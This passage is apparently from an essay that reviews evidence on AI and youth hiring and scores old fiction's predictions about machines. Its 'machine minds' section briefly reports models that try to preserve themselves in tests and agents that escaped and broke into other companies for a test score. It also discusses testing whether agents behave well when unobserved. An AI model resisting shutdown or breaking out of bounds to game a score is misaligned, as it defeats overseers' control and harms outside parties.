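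Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs, and nearly half of that gap comes from the growth in those other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Companies mostly cut hiring rather than dismissing people, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

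Economists disagree about whether AI is responsible. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, called that explanation flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show smaller gaps than their payroll data.

Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes research by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler on 243 million new hires in four English-speaking countries. Exposure to AI and suitability for working from home each appeared to predict a fall in junior hiring. When Lambert and Schindler considered them together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues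 also allowed for remote work, but the gap persisted in their data. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that can be done entirely on a computer are often both exposed to AI and suitable for remote work.

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, likewise found that hiring in France had changed but the number of jobs had not clearly fallen. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. But fewer people also left their jobs, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and other companies.

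Canadian evidence suggests a smaller role for AI. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), from Statistics Canada, found that employment had generally grown up to December 2025 in occupations both exposed and not exposed to AI. A later study from the same agency, covered in CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), also found little support for the idea that AI explains the decline. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness was concentrated among teenagers, few of whom would work in accounting or software development anyway. The Bank of Canada, however, found that since 2019 unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, although workers in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave a job.

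These results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Several show less hiring in exposed occupations, and none shows a general loss of jobs. The main dispute is over why hiring is lower.

Stable employment is also weak evidence about the long run. Suppose careers last 40 years, so 2.5% of workers retire each year, and companies replace only four-fifths of them. Employment then falls by only 0.5% a year, or less than 2% since ChatGPT came out, but it ends up 20% lower after 40 years. Fewer people would also have learned the work as juniors, so society could lose a skill even if no individual doctor or accountant lost it.

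Theophrastus was wrong about which kinds of work would be affected first. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed in France. Women hold nearly 63% of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs, compared with 49.5% of all jobs. Exposure does not mean a job will be lost, but office work is more exposed than much manual work. Wiener made a similar mistake when he predicted an abrupt end to repetitive factory labour. Within offices, though, the order is closer to what Theophrastus expected, because junior staff seem to be affected first. The machine that first worried him weighed coins in a bank, so he had some reason to think clerks were vulnerable.

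To find the cause, economists would need some companies to get access to AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Comparing companies that chose to adopt AI with those that didn't is less informative, because they may differ in other ways. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a noted sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, made a checkable forecast of job losses when he told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Even if he is right, the losses would fall far short of the idleness Theophrastus imagined.

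### Are machine minds cold and alien?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground mainly in occupations based on codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from books. One would expect this pattern from machines that learned from writing. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human documents, then refine it for particular uses.

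Eliot, Čapek and Campbell did not foresee machines like today's AI. Eliot's narrator Theophrastus imagined minds with no inner life, Čapek's robots began without feelings, and Campbell's F-2 coolly left its own maker broken. Marshall's machine learned from its own experience and Turing wanted a teacher to educate his, but neither man suggested that a machine might absorb much of what humanity had written before anyone taught it.

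As a result, language models can joke, console and flatter, but in the simulated market they got arithmetic wrong unless they wrote out their working. A robot in a 1920s story would have been perfect at arithmetic but unable to understand jokes. Estep compares the training text to a genome because it gives each new model human habits and values. The inheritance is Lamarckian because what people learn and often write about becomes part of the model. Estep concludes that current models already largely share human values.

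That is only partly reassuring, since people also write about lying, revenge and the fear of death. Estep argues that models that try to preserve themselves in tests are imitating people and have no drive of their own. But an agent that imitates a character who refuses to be switched off may still be hard to switch off. Later training can also make a model less like the human writing it learned from. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into other companies for a test score. People cheat on tests too, but this behavior is closer to that of Wiener's literal-minded machines than to human warmth.

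The claim that machine minds would be alien is harder to dismiss than the claim that they would be cold, because a model that writes like a friend still has no body or childhood and may be talking to many other people at the same moment. Its style is weak evidence of how it will act in situations that human writing rarely covers. Researchers could learn more by giving agents long tasks in which considerate behaviour lowers their score. If the agents remained considerate when they had no sign that anyone was watching, the human influence would extend beyond style to behaviour.

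It is not known whether any of these models is conscious, and their training makes it harder to find out. A model trained on millions of descriptions of pain and pleasure can produce another one whether or not it feels anything. Researchers could remove every mention of experience from the training text and see whether the model still wrote about experience, but the result would not be decisive. Some hints would probably survive in the text, and a model that never mentioned experience might still have it, as babies do. Settling the question would require a theory of what produces consciousness that had succeeded with humans and animals and also applied to computers. Without one, nobody can tell whether a world run by today's models would be the mute planet that Theophrastus described.

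### Hits, partial hits and misses

| Prediction | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competition stops owners from holding back alone (Butler) | Partial hit | AI company employees describe this pressure, but it already existed in Butler's day, and OpenAI did pause |
| People cannot switch the machines off (Butler, Kaczynski) | Not yet tested | OpenAI withdrew one popular model, but nobody has tried to do without AI altogether |
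| People lose skills that machines take over (Forster) | Partial hit | Doctors' unaided detection fell, but the cause is uncertain |
| Most people run out of work (Eliot) | Miss so far | Total employment in the US payroll sample has grown |
| Thinkers keep their work longest (Eliot) | Miss | Office work is among the most exposed, although juniors seem to suffer first |
| Machine minds are cold and logical (Čapek, Campbell) | Mostly a miss | Models learned from human writing |
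| Machines do without consciousness (Eliot) | Unresolved | No accepted test exists |
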